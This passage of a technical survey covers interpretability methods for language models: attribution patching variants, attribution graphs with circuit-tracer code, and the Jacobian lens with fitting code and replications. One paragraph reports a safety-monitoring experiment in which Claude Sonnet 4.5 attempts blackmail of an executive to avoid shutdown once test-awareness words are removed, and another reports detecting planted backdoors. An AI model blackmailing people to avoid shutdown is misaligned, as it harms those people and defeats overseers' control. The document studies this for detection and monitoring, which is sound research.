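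Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights. Plain attribution patching found the most important parts with less computation than alternatives that patched parts in groups or random subsets, and AtP* improved on it. When the prompt asked which country a city is in, the query and key correction accounted for most of the improvement in the attention parts, while GradDrop found a few neurons with large effects that plain attribution patching had missed. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated passages of text, so it doesn't seem to require carefully matched prompts.

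"AtP*: An efficient and scalable method for localizing LLM behaviour to components" recommends AtP* for a single pair of prompts. For averages over many pairs, it recommends the query and key correction for attention parts and plain attribution patching for neurons. Its experiments tested only how well the methods rank parts, so the results are not evidence that the size of a score is accurate.

A low-ranked part could still matter, so Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining parts and calculate a statistical upper limit on the largest effect the ranking could have missed.

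#### Integrating along the path

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the line between the two activations and multiplies that average by the change. As unit 3's pre-activation moves from −1 to 1, the gradient is 0 for the first half and 4 for the second. The average gradient is 2 and the change is 2, which gives the true effect of 4. For unit 2, the average gradient is −0.5 and the change is −2, which gives the correct effect of 1. With enough points on the line, the result for a single part equals its exact patching effect.

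Integrating over ten points, however, requires ten forward and ten backward passes, while an exact patch requires one forward pass. The method saves computation only if the activations of many parts change together, and this changes what the scores mean. Suppose y = min(a₁ + a₂, 1), and both activations go from 0 to 1. Patching either one alone raises y by 1. When they change together, y stops rising halfway along the path, so each part gets a score of 0.5.

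In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared several estimates with exact patching. They integrated each attention head separately and also tested a second-order correction that adds half the curvature times the square of the change. When the change is large, their method divides it into steps and applies the correction at each step.

The table shows the average error on the five parts with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the factual task, a random token replaced a word in the prompt.

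| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, ten points | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 3.3% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 17.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 40.6% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | not run | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2% | not run | 50.5% | 48.7% |
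| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8% | not run | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The corrections worked well on most IOI tests but hardly helped on facts. This is surprising because integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows. Either ten points are far too few for these prompts, or something other than curvature makes the estimates differ from the measured effects. The two multi-step methods agree closely on Gemma-2-2B, which makes the first explanation less likely.

 

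Zhang and Wang skipped integrated gradients on the larger models because they estimated that each task would take about 25 days on one graphics card. By their own count, though, integrated gradients with ten points and the second-order method with five steps both need ten backward passes per head, so it is unclear why only one was practical.

Their analysis does help locate the error. The curvature that matters comes from the whole network after the patched part, and it had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature of a neuron's own activation function. In the three-unit network, a second-order correction would not fix unit 3's score, because the ReLU has no curvature at −1.

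Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate to get a warning score. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were that wrong. In GPT-2, the score flagged a head that ranked 7th by exact patching and 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it up to 12th. For a single flagged head, an exact patch is better than the correction because it takes one forward pass, while the correction takes one forward pass and two backward passes.

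#### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, August 2025) introduced relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The estimate for part i becomes ρᵢ × (a′ᵢ − aᵢ), where ρᵢ is that coefficient. The method still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass uses the LRP rules for normalisation, activation functions and gated MLPs, but it left attention unmodified in the paper's tests.

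Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. Each cell in the table gives the correlation for attribution patching, followed by the one for RelP.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
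| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of 24 comparisons across eight models. The improvement was largest for the residual stream and MLP outputs, where normalisation and large changes make ordinary gradients unreliable. But agreement was much weaker on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. These results come from one task, and a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the scores are the right size.

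RelP also can't detect an effect that depends on switching a unit on. Unit 3's ReLU is off for the first input, so it passes back no relevance, and RelP's estimate before the ReLU is still zero.

#### Using a few exact patches

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses exact patches of some parts to correct the estimates for others. Within one prompt, many of the estimates' errors have the same sign, so the method patches a sample of parts with high, medium and low estimates, finds the median error and adds it to the estimate for every part it didn't patch. For example, if five sampled estimates are too low by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 2, it adds 0.2 to the rest. It then uses the remaining runs for exact patches of the parts with the largest estimates.

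With 256 exact patches per layer, this method reduced the average error for neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17 to 26 per cent, compared with using the same amount of computation only on the largest estimates. It also improved estimates in models with up to 32 billion weights. Because it adds the same amount to every estimate that was not measured exactly, it improves the sizes of those estimates more than their ranking.

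A version that learns each part's typical error from earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79 per cent on factual completions. Its initial measurements are only worthwhile over a few thousand prompts, so it is of little use for explaining a single prediction. In that case, it makes more sense to rank the parts with AtP* or RelP, patch the highest-ranked ones exactly and sample some of the rest.

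### Attribution graphs

The attribution-patching formula can also score the connections between parts, showing how the parts influence one another, which their individual scores don't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that edge attribution patching multiplies the change in what one part sends to another by the gradient at that connection. Two forward passes and one backward pass cover every connection, while exact patching needs a separate run for each. The resulting diagram, called a circuit, usually connects whole attention heads and MLPs, whose roles can be hard to interpret.

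Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts. Learned features can describe a model's computation more compactly. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) connects such features in an attribution graph. The graph describes one prediction on one prompt, without a second prompt for comparison.

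#### Replacing the MLPs

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates the model's MLPs. At each layer, it takes the residual stream as input and computes a large set of features. Each feature can contribute to the imitated MLP output at its own layer and all later ones. The transcoder learns to match the real MLP outputs while keeping only a few features active at once.

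Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To label a feature, people read the texts that activate it most strongly and look at which output tokens it promotes.

With its MLPs replaced, the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so it left out many easy cases.

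For the prompt under study, the method therefore adds back the difference between each real MLP output and its imitation, and shows these differences in the graph as error nodes. Adding them makes the adjusted model's output match the original model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the features work in the same way as the original MLPs.

#### Computing the edges

The next step uses stop-gradients to hold the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and the MLP outputs constant in the backward pass. The direct influence of one feature on the input to another is then linear, and the edge between them has an exact weight:

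edge weight = aₛ × eₜᵀ J dₛ.

Here aₛ is the source feature's activation, dₛ is the vector the feature adds to the residual stream per unit of activation, and eₜ is the direction that activates the target feature. J is the Jacobian from the source's position in the network to the target's, with the stop-gradients in place. A source feature that contributes to several layers has one such term for each layer, and the edge weight is the sum of these terms.

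Suppose a source feature has an activation of 2 and adds (3, 1) to the residual stream per unit of activation. An attention head copies half of this vector to the next token, where normalisation divides it by 2. The target feature sums the two coordinates. Each unit of the source's activation therefore contributes (3 + 1) × 0.5 / 2 = 1 to the target's pre-activation, so the edge weight is 2 × 1 = 2. If the target also receives 1.5 from a token's embedding and −0.5 from an error node, its pre-activation is 2 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 3.

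A single backward pass finds all the edges into one target. It starts from the direction eₜ and computes the vector-Jacobian product eₜᵀJ at every earlier position. Multiplying that product by each source's vector and activation gives the edge weights. Building the full graph takes one pass for every active feature and every chosen output logit, so a 20-token prompt with about a hundred active features per token could need around 2,000 passes.

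#### Pruning and drawing

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges with the most direct or indirect influence on the output. With the default settings, it typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes, and the remaining graph explains 20 per cent less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges can remain, so people group similar features by hand to make the diagram readable.

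In one example, the 18-layer model read "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completed the acronym with "DAG". The simplified graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and from there to features that promote "DAG". Other features respond to being inside an acronym. The graph suggests a testable mechanism, but its simplified form depends partly on how researchers labelled and grouped the features.

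### Making a graph with circuit-tracer

The open-source library circuit-tracer computes these graphs for models whose weights and transcoders are available. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, demonstrate it on Google's Gemma-2 with two billion weights:

```python
from circuit_tracer import ReplacementModel, attribute
from circuit_tracer.utils import create_graph_files

prompt = "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of"
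model = ReplacementModel.from_pretrained(
    model_name="google/gemma-2-2b", transcoder_set="gemma")
graph = attribute(prompt=prompt, model=model)
create_graph_files(
    graph_or_path=graph, slug="michael-jordan",
    output_path="./graph_files/",
    node_threshold=0.8, edge_threshold=0.95)
```

By default, the library explains the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95 per cent of the probability. The user can choose to explain a logit difference instead. Two thresholds set how much of the total influence to keep when pruning nodes and edges.

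The interface opens in a browser and has four panels. One shows the whole graph, and another lists the strongest connections into and out of the selected node. A third shows the texts that activate a feature and the tokens it promotes. In the last panel, users can pin important nodes, name them and group them. People who don't want to run the code can make graphs on the website Neuronpedia. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have worked together to replicate and extend the method.

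Hanna and colleagues tested the library on models with up to 14 billion weights. In the version they describe, the model has to fit on one graphics card. The transcoders are often much larger than the model itself, so the library keeps most of their weights on disk until it needs them. Long prompts are also difficult, because the number of active features grows with the number of tokens, and the table of edges grows with the square of the number of features. The user can limit how many nodes the library traces.

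### What the constants leave out

Holding the attention weights constant makes the edges exact, but the edges then don't show what caused those weights. In the numerical example, suppose the source feature also made the head attend to that token, and the embedding's contribution of 1.5 passed through the same head. Without the feature, the head might attend to a different token, and both contributions would disappear. The target's pre-activation would then fall by 3.5, although the edge weight is only 2.

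Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this happened in the acronym example, where the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They think it mainly affected which tokens the attention heads attended to. Later researchers have tried adding learned features for attention or the residual stream. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 approach that makes a model's attention sparser, so that one feature's influence on another passes through fewer components. This requires further training, so the graph describes the altered model rather than the original.

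Error nodes show where the transcoder failed to reproduce an MLP. They have no incoming edges, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. If much of the influence on a prediction comes from error nodes, the graph may have missed an important mechanism, even if the remaining features seem to explain the prediction well. Anyone publishing a graph should therefore report how much influence comes from error nodes, including any that pruning removed.

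Interventions can test the features that remain. In circuit-tracer, the user specifies a feature's layer, token position and number, along with its new value:

```python
new_logits, new_activations = model.feature_intervention(
    prompt, [(8, 3, 3829, 0.0)])
```

This sets feature 3829 in layer 8 to zero at position 3. If the graph is accurate for that feature, the features it supports should weaken and the logits should change in the expected direction. Ameisen and colleagues found that the results of such experiments generally matched their graphs in direction and pattern, with some deviations. The library can also restrict an intervention to direct effects, which the edges describe. A large difference between the restricted and ordinary results would mean that much of the feature's influence is through paths that its direct edges don't show.

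## Reading a layer's activations as words with the Jacobian lens

An attribution graph depends on a trained transcoder and on people who label its features. A lens is a quicker way to interpret a language model's activations. It turns the residual stream at one layer and token position into a ranked list of tokens from the model's vocabulary. The Jacobian lens does this with derivatives averaged over many texts. Fitting it to a model can take hundreds of thousands of backward passes, but applying it to a prompt afterwards requires only the activations from a forward pass.

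### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist published in 2020, treats the residual stream at a middle layer as if it came from the final layer. It applies the model's last normalisation and then the unembedding matrix, which gives every token a score. This works to some extent because each layer adds to the stream, so part of what an early layer adds reaches the end unchanged. But later layers can also move information from one direction to another, and the logit lens ignores these changes.

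Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, and the unembedding matrix uses the first as the logit of "spider" and the second as the logit of "ant". A middle layer outputs (1, 2), so the logit lens ranks "ant" first. If the remaining layers exchange the two coordinates, however, the final vector is (2, 1) and the model prefers "spider". (The example leaves out normalisation, which wouldn't change the order here.)

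The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes the remaining layers into account. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models published in July. It uses one matrix per layer:

J_ℓ = the average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t, and h_final,t′ is the final residual stream at the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 ordinary texts of 128 tokens each. To read an activation h, the lens multiplies it by this matrix and then continues as the logit lens does:

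lens(h) = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ h)),

where W_U is the unembedding matrix. In the example, J_ℓ has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it turns (1, 2) into (2, 1) and the lens ranks "spider" first. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens.

A Jacobian computed from a single text reflects both an activation's general tendency to make the model say a word and effects specific to that text. Averaging over texts is meant to keep only the general tendency. Because the lens also counts effects on later positions, a word can rank highly even if the model isn't about to say it.

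In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". At the last token, the intermediate result 21 ranked first in the readout about 71 per cent of the way through the model. The next result, 42, ranked first about 8 per cent further through the model, and the answer, 49, did so only in the final layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readouts were mostly noise in the first third of the model and became predictions of the next token in the last few layers.

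The tuned lens, an older alternative, uses a map trained for each layer to match the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found that it often shows the answer without the steps before it. On a question about a planet's colour, it gave "red" from early on, while the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". On six sets of prompts that each required a known, unspoken intermediate word, the J-lens found that word more reliably than the other two lenses in every set. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. They consider this an advantage, because the lens is supposed to reveal the steps before the answer.

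### Fitting the lens

The following code computes the matrices of every layer for one text in a Llama-style model from the Hugging Face library, with one backward pass for each output coordinate:

```python
e = model.get_input_embeddings()(tokens).detach().requires_grad_()
streams, handles = {}, []
for l, block in enumerate(model.model.layers):
    def keep(module, args, output, l=l):
        streams[l] = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
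    handles.append(block.register_forward_hook(keep))
try:
    model(inputs_embeds=e, use_cache=False)
finally:
    for handle in handles:
        handle.remove()

layers = list(streams)
z = streams[layers[-1]]
rows = {l: [] for l in layers}
for i in range(z.shape[-1]):
    grads = torch.autograd.grad(
        z[0, :, i].sum(), [streams[l] for l in layers], retain_graph=True)
    for l, g in zip(layers, grads):
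        rows[l].append(g[0, 16:-1].mean(0))
J = {l: torch.stack(r) for l, r in rows.items()}
```

Each backward pass starts from coordinate i of the final residual stream at every position at once. A token can't affect earlier positions, so the gradient at position t is the sum of the effects on that position and all later ones. Averaging this gradient over t gives row i of a layer's matrix, and the same pass gives row i for every layer. The user repeats these passes for each text and averages each layer's matrices across texts.

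These hooks, unlike the recorder in the hook example, keep the original tensors because `autograd.grad` needs their connection to the graph. To read layer `l`'s activation `h` on a new prompt, the user calls `model.lm_head(model.model.norm(J[l] @ h))` and sorts the scores.

The code sums over later positions, while the formula averages over them. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) notes the same difference between the paper and Anthropic's own code. If all texts have the same length and every pair of positions counts equally, the two versions differ only by a constant factor, which the normalisation removes. Averaging separately for each starting position would give a different matrix, because it would put more weight on pairs near the end of the text.

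The slice `16:-1` excludes the first 16 positions and the last one as starting points. The opening positions often act as attention sinks, meaning that many heads attend to them whatever they contain, and their activations are unusual.

#### How long fitting takes

Fitting the lens for GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights and a residual stream of width 1,024, takes 22.4 seconds per text on an Nvidia L4 graphics card. At that rate, 1,000 texts take about 6.2 hours.

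Far fewer texts may be enough. According to the guide to Anthropic's code, *jacobian-lens*, a lens fitted on about 100 texts is usable, and fitting it would take 37 minutes on the same card. On Sonnet 4.5, a J-lens fitted on only ten texts did better than the logit and tuned lenses.

Estimating the lens's matrix takes more texts for early layers than for late ones. In GPT-2 medium, the error in the matrix is about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20 for the same number of texts. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of texts, so layer 4 needs about 16 times as many to reach the same precision.

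Fitting becomes much slower as models grow, because a wider residual stream requires more backward passes and each pass takes longer. The model card *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* describes a lens for a model of width 6,144. Each text took about 526 seconds on a machine with eight H200 graphics cards, and all 250 texts took 18.6 hours on two such machines. The matrices for its 65 layers take up 9.8 GB at four bytes per number.

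Many users don't need to fit a lens themselves. The *Jacobian Lens* collection on Hugging Face contains fitted lenses for several open models, and Neuronpedia lets people try them in a browser.

#### How long reading takes

Reading one layer requires multiplying by J_ℓ and by the unembedding matrix, which is much larger because it has a row for every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 medium, a full readout at one layer adds about 17 per cent to the arithmetic of generating a token, and a full readout at all 24 layers takes about four times as much arithmetic as the model itself.

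A user who wants to watch for particular words can avoid most of this. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector of one token, and the token's score before normalisation is the dot product of that vector with the activation. If the user computes the vectors for the chosen words in advance, watching 1,000 words at five layers adds less than 2 per cent.

A list of watched words works best without the softmax, because softmax makes their scores sum to 1. If all the words concern violence, some of them will get a high probability even when the text is about the weather.

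### Testing the words by changing them

Reading a word from an activation doesn't show that the model used it. To test whether it did, Gurnee and colleagues swap two words inside the activation. They calculate how much of each word's J-lens vector the activation contains, swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

In the two-coordinate example, the J-lens vector is (0, 1) for "spider" and (1, 0) for "ant". The activation (1, 2) contains two units of the "spider" vector and one of the "ant" vector. Swapping these amounts gives (2, 1). The later layers turn this into (1, 2), so the model now prefers "ant".

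The actual test used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the readout at middle layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

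Exchanging the intermediate words took effect earlier in the model than exchanging the answers themselves, by a median of about 17 per cent of the model's depth. This suggests that the model computes the answer from the intermediate word. If exchanging the intermediate words changed the answer directly, because the vector for "spider" contained some of the vector for "8", it should take effect as late as exchanging the answers does.

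Another experiment tested whether the J-lens finds the part of an activation that affects the model's answer. Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept. They split each vector into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part usually accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the vector's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when they held the J-lens part constant in later layers.

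These are the paper's strongest results because they concern the model's answers and don't depend on whether a person finds the words plausible. But Anthropic hasn't published these models' weights, so outsiders can repeat the experiments only on other models.

#### Words that appear without affecting the answer

A word can appear in the readout even when the output doesn't depend on it. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task was. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

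Conversely, a model can use information that the lens doesn't show. When the model continued a text with fixed-width lines, it had to track the line's length to know where to break it. Yet no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

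This limits the use of the lens for safety monitoring, one of the main applications that Gurnee and colleagues propose. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout. Without intervention, the model said the situation was a test in 71 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in none of 180. After the researchers removed the J-lens vectors of 28 such words and word fragments, it said so in 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The lens had shown something that affected the model's behaviour. But a readout with no suspicious words wouldn't rule out a harmful plan, since a well-practised behaviour might not produce any.

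#### Other limits

The lens has one vector per token, so it can't show the full name of a concept that takes several tokens. "Photosynthesis" appears as the fragment "phot", and a reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for whole words by averaging activations just before the model would output them. These vectors handled longer words better but sometimes showed the final answer instead of the intermediate steps, as the tuned lens does.

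A readout is also only a list of words, so one containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. Some readouts make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know how many of these are noise and how many contain something that people fail to recognise.

### Mistakes that still give a plausible lens

*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a model card on Hugging Face, describes four mistakes its author made while writing code to fit the lens. Each version of the code ran normally and gave sensible-looking results. The author found the errors only by comparing the output with a lens someone else had published.

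One mistake was to record the input of each block (a transformer layer with its attention and MLP) instead of its output. A block's input is the previous block's output, so the code computed the right matrices for the wrong layers. The result still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the published lens, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. The author says the difference looked like noise. The corrected code reached 0.9984.

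On Olmo 3, two correct lenses fitted on separate sets of 25 texts had a similarity of 0.987. The comparison that gave 0.96 used a different model, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that 0.96 is too low for the choice of texts to explain.

Cosine similarity can also hide large differences. The card reports a similarity of 0.509 between the lenses of the final Olmo model and one whose weights are still random. They are similar because residual connections carry every vector v to the end unchanged and the layers only add to it, so both lenses contain the same v. Suppose the layers of one model add a vector a and those of the other add b, where v, a and b have equal length and are at right angles to one another. The cosine between v + a and v + b is 0.5, even though the layers added unrelated vectors. Subtracting v before the comparison leaves only what the layers added,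 and on Olmo this reduced the similarity to 0.008.

Settings also differ between published lenses. The Olmo lens measures effects at the second-to-last block and leaves out the first 4 positions of each text. The lens in *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* measures them at the last block and leaves out the first 16. Gurnee and colleagues used the second-to-last layer for Sonnet 4.5 because including the last one sometimes added noise to the readouts. Anyone comparing two lenses should first check that these settings match.

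A few exact tests can catch mistakes without a published lens:

- At the layer where the effects are measured, J should be the identity matrix.
- A change at one position should have no effect on earlier positions.
- Replacing J with the identity matrix should give exactly the logit lens's scores.

None of these would necessarily reveal that the hooks are one block off. To detect this, one can slightly change an activation at the named layer, as in the gradient check, and compare the effect on the final residual stream with the Jacobian for the same text.

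### A failed replication on GPT-2

An independent replication on GPT-2 found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at almost every layer. On GPT-2 small, it did better at none of the 11 layers tested. On GPT-2 medium, it did better at 1 of 23, where the correct token had a median rank of 220 with the J-lens and 221 with the logit lens.

The main test used 60 new prompts to measure how highly each lens ranked the token the model itself would predict next. On GPT-2 small, the logit lens gave that token a median rank between 1st and 43rd. The J-lens ranked it in the thousands at early layers and improved to between about 5th and 38th only at the last two layers.

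This result doesn't contradict the original paper, where the J-lens was also the worst at predicting the next token. The replication didn't test the lens's main purpose, which is finding unspoken intermediate words. A second test gives stronger evidence against the lens. Because the J-lens averages over later positions, it should predict the next several tokens well. But at layer 9 of GPT-2 small, its log-probabilities for tokens up to five places ahead were 8 to 9 units lower than the logit lens's, which makes those tokens thousands of times less likely.

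The replication first fitted the lens on 30 texts, and using 150 made little difference. Leaving out the opening positions had a much larger effect. As the number left out increased from 0 to 16 to 32, the average rank at early layers improved from 8,320 to 1,937 to 408, which was still far worse than the logit lens. On Sonnet 4.5, however, leaving out the first few positions gave no meaningful improvement.

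Keeping only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in each matrix improved the J-lens's average rank at 7 of the 11 layers. But its top predictions across all 60 prompts included only nine different tokens, all fillers such as commas and spaces. These are common in any text, so a lens can get a good average rank by always predicting them, and it helps to read the words before trusting that rank.

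GPT-2 may be a poor model for this comparison, since the logit lens works unusually well on it. A separate analysis of GPT-2 medium also found that the J-lens predicted the next token less well than the logit lens, and traced this to a few directions that the averaged Jacobian amplifies about ten times as much as the rest. These directions correspond more to grammar and punctuation than to meaning. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J reduces their influence, and at layer 12 this put the J-lens slightly ahead (0.294 against 0.275). For small models, it therefore makes sense to run both lenses and test any word that appears in only one.

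### The R-lens and the J++-lens

The J-lens is least readable in early layers, and the lens itself may be the cause. A derivative that passes through dozens of layers accumulates errors at every normalisation and gated MLP. The R-lens reduces these errors with the stop-gradients used in relevance patching, which are taken from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Attention and the rest of the fitting are unchanged. Because the backward pass no longer computes true derivatives, the R-lens can't be defined as an average effect of small changes, as the J-lens is.

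In several examples, the R-lens produced the relevant word much earlier.

| Token in the prompt | Word in the readout | First layer with the R-lens | First layer with the J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi" | "Japan" | 2 | 14 |
| "Jordan", in a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport | "basketball" | 4 | 20 |
| "aganst" | "against" | 4 | never |

Its developers tested both lenses on questions with a hidden intermediate step, foreign-language prompts, misspellings, rhymes and passages that suggest an unnamed concept. They counted how often the expected word was among each lens's top ten words. The R-lens did better on most models. Its advantage grew with model size and was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights. It had no advantage on the smallest standard model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

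The developers also ran ablations on 30 questions with a hidden intermediate step. They removed the intermediate word's vector from the activations at the second-to-last token and measured how much each model's accuracy fell. Removing the R-lens vector lowered accuracy more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens vector, except on the two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the ablation covered only the first half of the layers.

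These results suggest that some of the noise in early J-lens readouts comes from the method. They don't establish that the earliest words affect the answer. The ablation changed only the second-to-last token of each prompt. "Japan" appeared early at "sushi", one word before that token. A model may associate sushi with Japan at layer 2 without using that association for the answer. Removing the vector at that token and layer, "sushi" at layer 2, would test this directly.

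Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that the J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, also uses LRP in the backward pass, but sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and computes a separate average Jacobian for each. It then combines the eight matrices, with weights chosen so that the lens reveals the hidden step in a set of practice questions. A cluster that produces incoherent words gets a small or negative weight. Because the lens is partly trained on these questions, good results on similar ones are weaker evidence than they would be for the J-lens.

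Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested the lenses on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on, which they planted in Qwen3.5-4B. They took the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed the weights and translated them into words with each lens. With the J++-lens, a word naming the backdoor ranked in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings, and it ranked higher than with the logit lens in all 12. The J-lens gave a better median rank across layers than the logit lens in 10 settings, but it seldom improved the ranking that combined all layers, because it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers.

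This is useful evidence from a task that the lenses' developers didn't design. However, the scoring depended on knowing the target word in advance, and an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor would have to pick that word out of the lists. The test also concerns changes to weights, so it doesn't show whether a lens correctly explains a single prediction.

### What the averaging favours

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, ask which directions in the residual stream survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, they show that the length of the vector J v is a product of three numbers:

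‖J v‖ = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c.

The first, a, is the average size of the change in the final residual stream when the activation moves along v. The other two, ρ_τ and ρ_c, are between 0 and 1. ρ_τ is the share of this effect that remains after averaging over later positions, so it is high if the effect is similar from one token to the next. ρ_c is the share that then remains after averaging over texts, so it is high if the direction has the same effect in different contexts.

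For example, suppose a small step along v raises one final coordinate by 1 in half of all texts and by 3 in the other half, with the same effect at every later position. The average effect is 2, both shares are 1, and the lens keeps the whole effect. If the step instead raises the coordinate by 3 in half of the texts and lowers it by 3 in the rest, the average size of the effect is 3 but ρ_c is zero. The direction then has no influence on the readout, despite its large effect in every text. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt saying that today is opposite day, which would change how the model has to process everything that follows.

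The theory predicts that the lens will favour steady themes, such as a document's topic, over features that change with every token, such as the type of word. Gurnee and colleagues found that the same words tend to stay at the top of the readout across nearby positions, and took this as evidence that the middle layers hold lasting, abstract content, but some of that persistence probably comes from the averaging. The exchange experiments are better evidence, because the way the researchers chose the vectors doesn't guarantee that changing them will produce the right new answer.

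Ostrow and colleagues also prove that a direction the lens favours can account for any share of the activation's variance. The finding that J-lens vectors explain at most a tenth of the variance is therefore weak evidence of how important they are.

The theory was tested on a small artificial task in which a model has to track hidden states. Both an ideal statistical filter and a small transformer solved the task, and changing how long the states lasted or how quickly they rotated altered the lens's response as the theory predicted. In four open language models, the averaged Jacobian also differed markedly from the Jacobians of individual texts. The toy task supports the account of what the lens selects, but it is much simpler than language, so it can't show how much a readout from a real language model leaves out.

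### Jacobians for a single prompt

For explaining a single prediction, the Jacobian for that prompt is more relevant than the average Jacobian. In the two-coordinate example, the later layers swap the coordinates on average, but suppose they leave the coordinates in place for one unusual prompt. With the activation (1, 2), the model's output then favors "ant", while the J-lens still ranks "spider" first.

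One backward pass from a logit difference is enough to compare two words the user has already chosen. The gradient of a token's logit with respect to the layer's activations is the single-prompt counterpart of that token's J-lens vector, apart from the final normalisation. The lens is more useful when the user doesn't yet know which words to ask about.

The detached Jacobian, another version for a single prompt, uses stop-gradients to hold constant the parts of the calculation that make the model nonlinear. For SiLU, this is the substitution LRP makes, which turns the function into multiplication by 0.73 when its input is 1. Doing this throughout the model produces a matrix that reconstructs the output exactly from the input. Gurnee and colleagues contrast this with their own method, which uses one matrix for all prompts but is not exact on any one of them.

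The matrix is exact only for that one input. If SiLU's input rose to 2, the correct multiplier would be 0.88, so the matrix doesn't predict what the model would do if the prompt changed. Holding the attention weights constant also hides what caused them, as it does in attribution graphs.

### Reading gradients as words

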